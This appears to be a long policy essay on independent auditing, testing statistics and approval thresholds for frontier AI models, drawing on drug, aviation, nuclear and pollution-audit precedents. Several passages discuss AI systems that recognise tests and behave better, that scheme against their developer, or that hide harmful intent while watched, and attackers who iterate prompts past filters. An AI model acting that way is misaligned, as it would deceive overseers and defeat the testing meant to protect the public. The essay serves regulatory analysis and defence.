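|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Demonstrated competence, with experience of employing or hiring frontier-safety experts | No financial interest in either direction; no payment that depends on the result | The developer |
| California's AB 1405 | A team that together has the necessary skills | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no auditing of the firm's own work | The company, from a public registry |
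| Anthropic's framework | Published standards and perhaps a licence | No financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts among the reviewers | The developer, with random assignment as an option |
| EU code of practice | Expertise in the particular risk and experience of testing models | No financial or managerial dependence on the developer | The developer |
| EU rules for notified bodies | Skilled staff, whom a national authority assesses | No stake in the product, no consultancy and no ties to competitors | The provider, from an approved list |

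From 2029, only firms on California's registry may sell audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. To register, a firm describes its services, methods and any accreditations, but does not take a test. The registry must carry a statement that California does not endorse the firms on it. Officials can remove a firm that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the independence rules.

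The legislature also weakened the bill's rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while they are working on the audit, so Marlow could hire its auditor the day after the audit ends. An audit firm also may not assign someone to audit work for which that person had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months.

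California's second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), is more selective. A state agency has until January 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the scheme as voluntary. Under an early version, courts hearing injury suits would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise. Dropping this presumption was probably wise, because it would have made a certificate from a lenient verifier valuable to a careless company.

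Under the EU code, a developer that looks early for an outside evaluator and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. It may also skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The first exception is reasonable in a young field with few evaluators, but a developer could qualify for it by offering low fees or unworkable terms, so officials should ask to see the offers it made.

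Stricter rules apply to notified bodies, which assess some high-risk AI systems but not general-purpose models. A national authority examines each body before it starts work, monitors it afterwards and can withdraw its status. The body must also carry liability insurance, unless the state accepts liability or does the assessment itself. A provider may choose any notified body on the list, except that a public authority assesses certain systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities.

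US federal proposals have moved further away from letting developers choose their auditors. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, and revisions to the bill would let the government assign them. Such a law might also replace the Illinois rules because, according to Morrison Foerster, a developer can meet the state's requirements by following an equivalent federal regime, but only if that regime also requires independent audits.

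### How a developer can shop for leniency

In a hypothetical example, Marlow asks three firms to bid for the audit of Plover. One wants ten weeks and plans to invent new attacks on the safeguards. Another wants six weeks. The third offers to finish in three weeks, using only published attacks. Marlow chooses the three-week audit. All three firms are competent, none owns shares in Marlow and the fee doesn't depend on the result, so the choice would satisfy the Illinois rules. The two losing firms then have reason to offer shorter, less demanding audits the following year.

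An auditor can be lenient without lying by not looking very hard, and the reward is next year's contract. If the work brings in $2 million of profit a year and Marlow usually keeps an auditor for five years, a harsh first report puts the remaining four years' profit, $8 million, at risk. A ban on payments that depend on the result does not remove this incentive. The pressure is worse in a small market, because each client is a larger share of the auditor's possible clients.

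Because disasters are rare, a lenient auditor could collect fees for many years before anyone discovered its mistakes, even though approving a model shortly before it caused a disaster might ruin the firm's reputation and end its business. Anthropic calls the problem "evaluator shopping". It proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and perhaps assign highly rated ones to developers at random when the stakes are high.

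### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that such changes work comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to hire auditors to measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

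The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
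- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had technicians repeat measurements at plants under the old system and found that the auditors' reports were mostly false. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

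Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly in the new one. This suggests that false reporting in the old system came from its incentives rather than from a lack of skill or a few dishonest firms.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. A standard deviation measures how widely the plants' pollution levels vary. This modest average fall came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Honest reports would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had been unable to punish anyone.

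Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have produced most of the improvement, or it might have been enough that auditors knew someone could repeat their measurements. A legislator who adopted only the cheapest change could not count on an 80 percent improvement.

The lesson applies only partly to AI. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable number, but there is no similarly simple way to check a judgement that Plover's remaining risk is acceptable. Regulators could still recheck the parts of an audit that have definite answers, such as whether an attack gets past the filters or whether the account team responded to an alert on a given date. An auditor who got many of those wrong would deserve less trust on matters of judgement.

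### The PIP breast implants

Gujarat's auditors often knew that their figures were wrong, but the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived the organisation that was checking it. PIP filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its application. Surgeons put the implants into hundreds of thousands of women around the world.

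Under EU law, PIP chose and paid a notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, to assess its quality system. TÜV Rheinland inspected the factory regularly but announced its visits, and PIP's employees hid the industrial gel beforehand. French officials discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010. A French court convicted PIP's founder of aggravated fraud in 2013.

Courts took much longer to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was also responsible. A German patient argued that the inspectors could have found the fraud by reading PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they did have to investigate if they saw signs that a device might not comply. The court left national law to determine whether patients could claim compensation from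 these bodies. In 2021, a Paris appeals court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company maintained that it was itself a victim of the fraud.

The missing safeguard was an unannounced inspection that compared the product with the purchasing records. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires a surprise visit at least once every five years. An equivalent check at Marlow would be an unannounced visit to compare the version of Plover serving customers with the version the auditor tested.

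### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than the EU in delegating its checks. It lets some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on the agency's behalf. Boeing still pays them, so they are not third-party auditors.

The MCAS software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed the crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

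According to the committee, at least four of the employees representing the FAA knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake. Such a delay could be catastrophic, but the committee found no evidence that any of the four had told the FAA about the test. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

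In this case, the employees who represented the FAA lacked protection from their employer, and the FAA did not directly review a new feature that could crash an aircraft. Congress addressed both problems in December 2020 by giving the FAA a say over which employees could represent it, prohibiting companies from interfering with them, and limiting the delegation of decisions about novel, safety-critical features. Under a similar limit for AI, a regulator could delegate a routine check of Marlow's records but would have to examine a new kind of safeguard itself.

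### Remedies and their costs

Random assignment removes an auditor's incentive to win over clients, but the field may have too few auditors for a meaningful draw. If only three firms are qualified to audit Plover and one of them has advised Marlow, only two can enter the draw. A random choice might also send cybersecurity specialists to judge a biological risk. Officials could hold a separate draw for each subject and bar the chosen auditor from selling Marlow other services for several years.

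Pooled fees stop a developer from threatening to withhold an auditor's payment. Each developer would pay into a common fund, which would pay the auditors. Someone would have to set the auditors' fee. If it is too low, they will hurry. If it covers only a fixed number of days, an auditor who finds something alarming on the last day cannot afford to investigate. The fund therefore needs a reserve for extra work, which auditors can draw on without asking the developer.

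Rotating auditors brings in people who have not grown used to a company's explanations. US law makes the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit step down after five years, although the audit firm can stay. Replacing the whole firm would be a stronger measure, but the new firm would spend its first months learning how Marlow's systems work. Since those systems may change completely within a year, an AI auditor's knowledge of a company goes out of date quickly, and rotation therefore loses less useful knowledge than it seems to.

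Cooling-off periods reduce the temptation for auditors to use an audit to win a job with the developer. They are expensive for auditors, because the developers they may not join pay the most for their skills. A two-year ban could deter good researchers from becoming auditors. A shorter ban that covers only the companies a person has audited would do less harm, especially if the fund paid part of the lost salary.

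Regulators can also inspect the auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board that examines the work of firms auditing listed companies. An AI equivalent could reopen a sample of finished audits, read the working papers and repeat some of the tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat. But inspectors need the same rare skills as auditors, so a regulator that turned to private auditors because it had no experts would be unable to judge their work.

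Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful even when nobody is inspecting them. But no ordinary audit firm could pay for a $1 billion disaster, and insurers may refuse to cover one. Firms could respond by leaving the market or by writing reports too cautious to base a decision on. A reasonable compromise would be to cap damages for honest mistakes at an amount that insurers will cover, and remove the cap for auditors who knowingly sign a false report.

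Repeat testing and barring developers from paying their auditors directly look like the best value. Both were part of the Gujarat reform, and neither requires many auditors. Random assignment of auditors can follow as more firms qualify.

### Auditors inside the company

California may supervise developers more closely. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), introduced on 7 December as AB 1, would have the state assign "embedded evaluators" to large frontier developers, meaning companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The Illinois audit rule uses revenue instead, so a well-funded company with little revenue could fall under the California bill but not the Illinois law.

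The bill would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. An evaluator inside the company could see whether they did, whereas an annual auditor would have to reconstruct events from records. The company would also find it harder to fake compliance in front of someone who works there every day than in front of an inspector who announces a visit.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the bill, subject to technical corrections, and says that it follows the recommendations of a report from Governor Gavin Newsom's administration. California's justice department is one of the sponsors. Congress could overrule the California bill, however, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a draft federal bill would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

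Working inside a company can also make an evaluator less independent. US bank regulators have long placed examiners in large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. An evaluator who eats lunch with Marlow's engineers every day may start to share their view that a deadline matters more than one last test. The state could move evaluators to another company every year or two and have them report to a supervisor who works elsewhere.

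### Is a private market needed?

In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan questions whether the United States should build a private audit industry. Private assessors are useful when officials have too many assessments to do themselves, as with security checks on cloud services sold to federal agencies. With about five frontier developers to assess, Khan argues, government assessors might be quicker to establish and easier to keep independent. They would also have better access to the classified information that some tests require.

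If five developers each release four important models a year and each assessment takes a team six weeks, the work comes to 120 team-weeks, enough for about three teams. Assessing an equal number of internal models as well would bring the total to about five teams, which is still a small agency by government standards. Khan accepts that the volume could grow and that a mixture of public and private assessors would then be reasonable.

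Pay is a bigger obstacle than the number of teams. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects scarce experts and classified computing facilities to strain that budget more than the cost of running the models. OpenAI wants CAISI to have special hiring powers like those the government used for its semiconductor programme. These would speed up recruitment but not close the gap with industry salaries. Private audit firms can pay more, which may attract some new experts, but they otherwise recruit from the same small group of people.

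Private firms may be able to expand faster than government agencies when several developers finish models at once, because agencies usually take longer to hire and to approve spending. But before a private audit system can be trusted, the government would have to write accreditation rules, hire inspectors and set up a payment fund. Direct government assessment is therefore probably faster for the first few years.

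Government assessors may not be independent of developers. Many will have worked for a frontier developer, because few other places teach the necessary skills, and many will hope to return. Khan therefore wants cooling-off periods and rules on when assessors must recuse themselves from cases involving a former employer. Developers could also influence assessors by helping to design the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it measures. Khan would accept the companies' technical advice but have CAISI publish the methods, get independent experts to validate them and keep the final decision over their content.

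The most serious objection to using only government assessors is that if the same officials design the test, run it and decide whether a company may release its product, they can punish a company that has annoyed the president. Classified results would make this hard to prove. The danger is real, even though OpenAI's objection to a single gatekeeper also serves its own interests, since the company would prefer to have none.

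Legislators can reduce the risk of bias in government testing without returning the choice of auditor to the developer. One agency could test the model and another could decide whether to approve it. A developer that disputed a result could ask for a second assessment by an accredited private firm, which it would neither select nor pay directly. That firm would have enough access to the model to show if an official had exaggerated its capabilities.

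## How much evidence of safety is enough

No amount of testing can show that a general-purpose model is harmless, so a regulator has to decide how much doubt to accept before approving a release. The decision depends partly on what the developer claims about the model and how likely the tests were to expose a false claim. It also depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one.

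### Three claims a developer can make

Marlow could defend releasing Curlew by claiming that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards stop people from using that ability, or that the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

A lack of ability is the easiest of these to test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a strict version of the claim, that the model cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. Testers can check this by measuring uplift with the filters off. If Curlew adds nothing, it hardly matters whether its filters work or whether someone steals its weights. The main doubt is whether the testers tried hard enough. The same paper accepts a model's trained refusals as support for this kind of argument, which seems too generous, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

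As models improve, fewer developers can make this claim. One model has already completed all of AISI's attack simulations, so its developer would have to rely on safeguards.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* breaks the claim about safeguards into parts: the model could cause serious harm, but the developer restricts it, nobody will modify it to escape the restrictions, and nobody will steal the weights. Marlow would need attack exercises, access logs and security inspections to support the claim. It is harder to prove because it covers everything people might try, including methods nobody has invented yet. It also has to stay true for as long as the model is in use.

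To show that the residual risk is acceptable, Marlow would have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. Testers can measure only some of this. Even with perfect figures, someone would have to decide how much risk the public should bear.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that testers send Curlew 3,000 dangerous requests, drawn at random from those it will face after release, and the filters stop every one. If the filters fail at a rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

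After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. Over 10 million similar requests, that rate would produce about 10,000 failures. The real number could be zero, but the test cannot rule out 10,000. There would be fewer disasters than failures, because an attacker usually needs more than one forbidden answer to cause a disaster.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean trials different limits require:

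| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures at that rate in 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 100 |

Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, concludes that existing tests detect common failures well but are poor at detecting rare ones. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails 1 percent of the time would pass all of them only 0.5 percent of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would pass all of them 95 percent of the time.

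The calculation changes when an AI agent has to complete several steps to do harm. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task with four stages. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each stage ten times, and it fails all 40 times. The testers want to be 97.5 percent confident that the agent has no more than a 1 percent chance of completing the whole task.

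This record is good enough for up to 169 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. A regulator reading a clean report on Plover would therefore need to know whether the model could keep its foothold in a company's network after a failed step. Both figures also depend on the agent being no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the 40 runs cannot show.

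### Attackers do not choose at random

The rule of three works if the trials are independent and resemble what will happen after release. Attackers undermine both assumptions. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past Curlew's filters. A random sample of 3,000 would miss it 97 percent of the time. But an attacker keeps trying wordings until one works, then reuses it and perhaps posts it online. From then on, the failure rate among attackers could be close to 100 percent, far above the supposed upper limit of 0.1 percent.

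Test prompts are rarely independent. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a filter that stops one version will probably stop the others. Under a standard correction that Kaur describes, 3,000 prompts in families of 25 contain about as much information as 880 independent prompts if results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. That raises the upper limit on the failure rate to roughly 0.34 percent, or 34,000 possible failures in 10 million attempts. The developer may also have adjusted its filters to pass the test, a problem that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers for automated systems in general.

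Skilled attackers test a model more realistically than fixed prompts do, but they produce far fewer independent trials. Kaur counts an expert's 100 messages as one trial if each is based on the last reply. To repeat the trial, someone else must start again without knowing what the first expert tried. If five separate teams attack Curlew for a fortnight and all fail, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on a similar team's chance of success is 45 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/5)).

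The rule of three can understate the evidence from ten weeks of expert work because it ignores the teams' skill. Suppose that a team breaks into 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones, and that in a passive test the unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable model half as often. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attack by that team is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from the passive test. If the team also broke into 85 percent of acceptable models, even five failed attacks would be slightly weaker evidence than that single one.

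A regulator therefore needs to know how often testers find a flaw when one exists. It can measure this by having them test a model known to have a dangerous ability, much as it could test prospective auditors with planted faults. Laboratories often build such models, but Kaur writes that almost none publish the detection rate. In nine public safety documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials.

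### The approval threshold

Once a regulator knows how good a test is, it can work out whether a pass is enough to justify release. Suppose that releasing a safe model brings a benefit *B*, releasing a dangerous one causes a loss *H*, and refusing a release brings neither. If the probability that the model is dangerous is *p*, the expected gain from release, (1 − *p*)*B*, exceeds the expected loss, *pH*, when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). With *B* = 1 and *H* = 99, the regulator should approve the release if that probability is below 1 percent.

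By the same formula, a regulator that requires 95 percent confidence that a model is safe is treating the release of a dangerous model as 19 times as bad as rejecting a safe one.

Refusal is rarely permanent, so *B* should include only what people would lose by waiting. If the public would lose a tenth of the model's benefit during three more months of testing, *B* falls to 0.1 and the threshold to about 0.1 percent. Waiting makes sense only if the extra tests could change the decision.

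Of 10,000 models like Plover, the regulator would expect 5 percent, or 500, to be dangerous. A test that catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones would let through 50 dangerous models and 8,550 safe ones. A model that passes therefore has a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous, which is below the 1 percent threshold, so the regulator can approve it.

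If the test catches only 60 percent of dangerous models, 200 of them pass along with the same 8,550 safe ones. A model that passes now has a 2.3 percent chance of being dangerous, and the regulator should refuse it or ask for more evidence. Outsiders cannot tell the two results apart, because in both cases the developer can truthfully say that its model passed a government test. The weaker test might catch fewer dangerous models because it uses too few methods of attack, or because the models recognise the test and behave better.

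### What an audit adds to a government test

A second test of the weaker kind would catch 60 percent of the 200 dangerous models that the first one missed, leaving 80. It would also wrongly flag 10 percent of the remaining safe models, leaving 7,695. The chance that a model that passes both tests is dangerous would then be 1.03 percent, just above the 1 percent threshold. The inputs are too rough for that difference to matter, so a regulator might approve the release on condition that Marlow limits access at first.

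This improvement depends on the two tests' errors being independent. If both use the same 100 laboratory questions, they will probably miss the same models.

| Evidence that the model has passed | Remaining chance of danger |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One test that catches 90% | 0.6% |
| One test that catches 60% | 2.3% |
| Two tests that each catch 60%, with independent errors | 1.0% |
| Two tests that each catch 60%, with identical errors | 2.3% |

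Most real cases fall between the last two rows. If the second test caught only 40 of the 200 dangerous models that the first missed, the chance of danger would still be 2.0 percent.

An audit is most useful when the auditor works differently from the government testers, for example by reading Marlow's logs. The two are then less likely to miss the same problems than two laboratories using the same questions. The audit adds nothing if the auditor only reads the government's report and agrees with it. Approval from an auditor who passes 95 percent of dangerous models and 95 percent of safe ones is also worthless, because it doesn't change the probability that the model is dangerous.

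Auditors can also improve the government's test. Suppose the test catches only 60 percent of dangerous models because developers often supply an early version. If an auditor ensures the testers get the final version, and this raises the figure to 90 percent, a model that passes has a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous. In this example, that reduces the risk more than adding an independent second test would. A regulator with a limited budget might therefore ask auditors to check the test conditions before paying them to repeat the test.

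Requiring a model to pass both the test and the audit means flagging more safe models. With the figures above, this rule would wrongly flag 1,805 of the 9,500 safe models, compared with 950 for one test alone. If passing either were enough, only 95 would be flagged, but the chance that an approved model was dangerous would rise to 3.3 percent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes the same choice for any group of reviewers. Stricter rules suit safety reviews, where a wrong acceptance is the worse error, and looser ones suit a search for promising ideas, where missing a success is worse. A regulator can soften the strict rule by investigating flagged models before refusing to release them.

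### Substantial evidence for drugs

US law requires "substantial evidence" of a drug's benefits, which must come from well-controlled studies by qualified experts. A standard trial allows a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will appear to work. The equivalent error in AI testing is passing a dangerous model. A test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models misses 10 percent, which is four times the error rate allowed in a single standard drug trial.

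The FDA traditionally wanted two trials before approving a drug. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) explain that a second trial cuts the chance of a false success from 250 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000, because a useless drug would have to succeed by chance twice. As senior FDA officials, they nevertheless announced that the normal requirement would become one good trial with confirmatory evidence, which might come from the biology of the disease or from related drugs. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

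Prasad and Makary's argument for requiring only one drug trial applies poorly to AI. It relies on scientists' growing understanding of how drugs act in the body, but scientists do not understand a frontier model's inner workings well enough for an explanation of its behaviour to replace a second test.

In draft guidance from June 2026, the FDA proposed a more useful approach, in which the required statistical strength would depend on how likely the drug was to work before the trial began. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that the usual 2.5 percent threshold might be too lenient for an unpromising drug and unnecessarily strict for a promising one. The starting probability matters in the AI calculation too. If 20 percent of models like Plover were dangerous instead of 5 percent, a pass on the better test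 would leave a 2.7 percent chance of danger, and the regulator would need more evidence.

Leaving out failed trials can distort the evidence for a drug, just as private retests would distort Marlow's evidence. In *A simulation study of the strength of evidence*, researchers simulated drugs with exactly two statistically significant trials. When those two were among many trials, the combined results of all the trials sometimes favoured the conclusion that the drug had no effect.

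### How strict drug approval should be

Under a fixed 2.5 percent limit, approving a useless drug counts as equally bad whatever disease it is meant to treat. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, instead calculated the limit that would do patients the least harm. They used data on the burden of each disease to compare the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects to the harm of rejecting one that works.

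For pancreatic cancer, the best limit was 27.9 percent, more than 11 times the usual figure. Patients with that disease have far more to lose from never getting a drug that works than from taking one that fails. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best limit was 1.2 percent, so the usual standard was too lenient.

A regulator could similarly demand less evidence for an AI tool that summarises medical notes than for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. But Montazerhodjat and Lo could measure both errors by their effects on the health of patients with the same disease. The people who benefit from Plover may be software engineers, while the victims of an attack may never have used it. Weighing the engineers' gains against the victims' losses requires a judgement about fairness as well as an estimate of harm. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation*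 argues that even in medicine, how much uncertainty a regulator accepts is a matter of preference that science cannot settle.

### Failure targets for aircraft

Aviation regulators set explicit targets that become stricter as the possible harm increases. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few passengers should occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. A catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

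Nobody could demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours by flying. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

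The FAA does not rely on such calculations alone. Manufacturers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and look for common causes that could disable several systems at once. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and lets manufacturers use a disciplined development process to reduce errors.

AI developers cannot copy the calculation, because they have no failure rates for the parts of a neural network. The rule against single failures is easier to apply to AI. A regulator could refuse any design that gives dangerous help in response to one cleverly worded prompt, and require a second barrier, such as staff who watch accounts for misuse. It would also have to check whether the barriers could fail for the same reason. Two filters trained on the same examples may miss the same prompt, so counting them as independent would make the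 model look much safer than it is.

### Safety cases in nuclear power

Britain's nuclear operators must justify a reactor's safety in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator looks for weaknesses in the operator's argument and uses numerical targets in its assessment. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, its upper limit on the probability is 1 in 100,000 a year for each site, and its long-term objective is 1 in 10 million. Even an operator that meets the targets must reduce the risk further wherever reasonably practicable.

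In a safety case for Curlew, the main claim might be that releasing it would not meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. To support that claim, Marlow would need separate evidence that the filters stop dangerous requests, that they cover every route to the model, that thieves cannot reach the weights, and that the version on sale is the one the testers examined. Writing out the argument would have exposed the gap in Curlew's programming interface, since Marlow would have had no evidence that the filters covered it.

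AI safety cases usually rest on three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model cannot do the harm, a control argument is that safeguards would prevent it, and an alignment argument is that the model would not try to cause harm even if it could. Alignment arguments are especially hard to support with tests, because a model that intended harm would have reason to behave well while people were watching.

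An argument can look complete and still leave out a danger. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. One branch of the case relied on the model's lack of stealth and of awareness of its own situation, but did not show that every route to harm required those abilities. In other safety-critical industries, engineers normally list the hazards first and then address each one. The full case included such a list elsewhere, along with more controls.

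Safety cases have also failed in practice. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. A public review in 2009 found that the engineers had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) calls for AI developers to adopt more of the methods of established safety engineering. That would help, but a regulator would still need staff whose job is to look for flaws in a developer's safety case.

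### How developers and the EU define acceptable risk

Frontier developers describe their limits in their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 of them and found very different definitions of unacceptable harm:

- OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
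- xAI set its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- Meta listed particular disasters to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.
- Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.
- Anthropic wanted safeguards that would make it highly unlikely that people could consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe.

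None of the 12 developers specified both the size of a disaster and the probability of it that they would accept. OpenAI's definition describes the outcome it wants to avoid but gives no acceptable probability, and a limit of 1 percent would call for very different safeguards than a limit of one in a million. No developer set a measurable target for protection against misuse either, such as fewer than 1 percent of attacks succeeding.

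Some frameworks also assessed a model's risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's framework said the company might lower its required safeguards if another company had released an equally dangerous model without them, since Anthropic's own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer followed it, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

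Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, graded the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI got 33 and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so many of the gaps in one developer's framework were already filled in another's.

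These grades measure companies' written promises, and a developer might do more or less in practice. The scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks, G42's, which came third. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the grading ended. The finding about probability is less open to dispute than the scores, because anyone can check whether a framework states a probability.

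The EU's code of practice requires more structure but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that signs it must define measurable risk tiers for each major danger, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The company must allow a safety margin and may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Two developers could therefore both follow the code and accept very different chances of the same disaster, although the AI Office could question their reasons.

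California's law takes a similar approach, with fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Such a law can reward vague wording unless officials also set minimum requirements for what a framework must contain, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate."

### Whether to set a number

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that every approval already implies one. If a regulator allows the release of Plover, it has accepted some chance of disaster, and leaving the number unstated makes it harder to challenge. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated limit makes any later weakening visible. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. xAI's Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

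The main objection to a precise threshold is that nobody knows the probability of a harm that has never happened, which is also one of Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about drug-style approval. The threshold could give false confidence. An official who wanted to approve a model could keep the 1 percent limit and assume a lower chance of danger at the start.

More testing will not always provide enough evidence of safety. Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful output, one half the other, and calculates that if the higher rate is below about one in 70,000 attempts, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful output would not double the odds that the lower rate is the true one. For dangers that rare, Kaur thinks regulators should require other kinds of evidence instead of larger tests.

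The objection is strong against using a single probability of catastrophe as the pass mark, but much weaker against numerical limits on things people can measure. A regulator could limit how often trained attackers get past the filters and how long staff take to notice the attackers. Where it cannot estimate a probability, it could require particular safeguards, as the FAA does for emergency evacuation equipment. Too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate its probability, so the agency exempts the equipment from the general failure targets and requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

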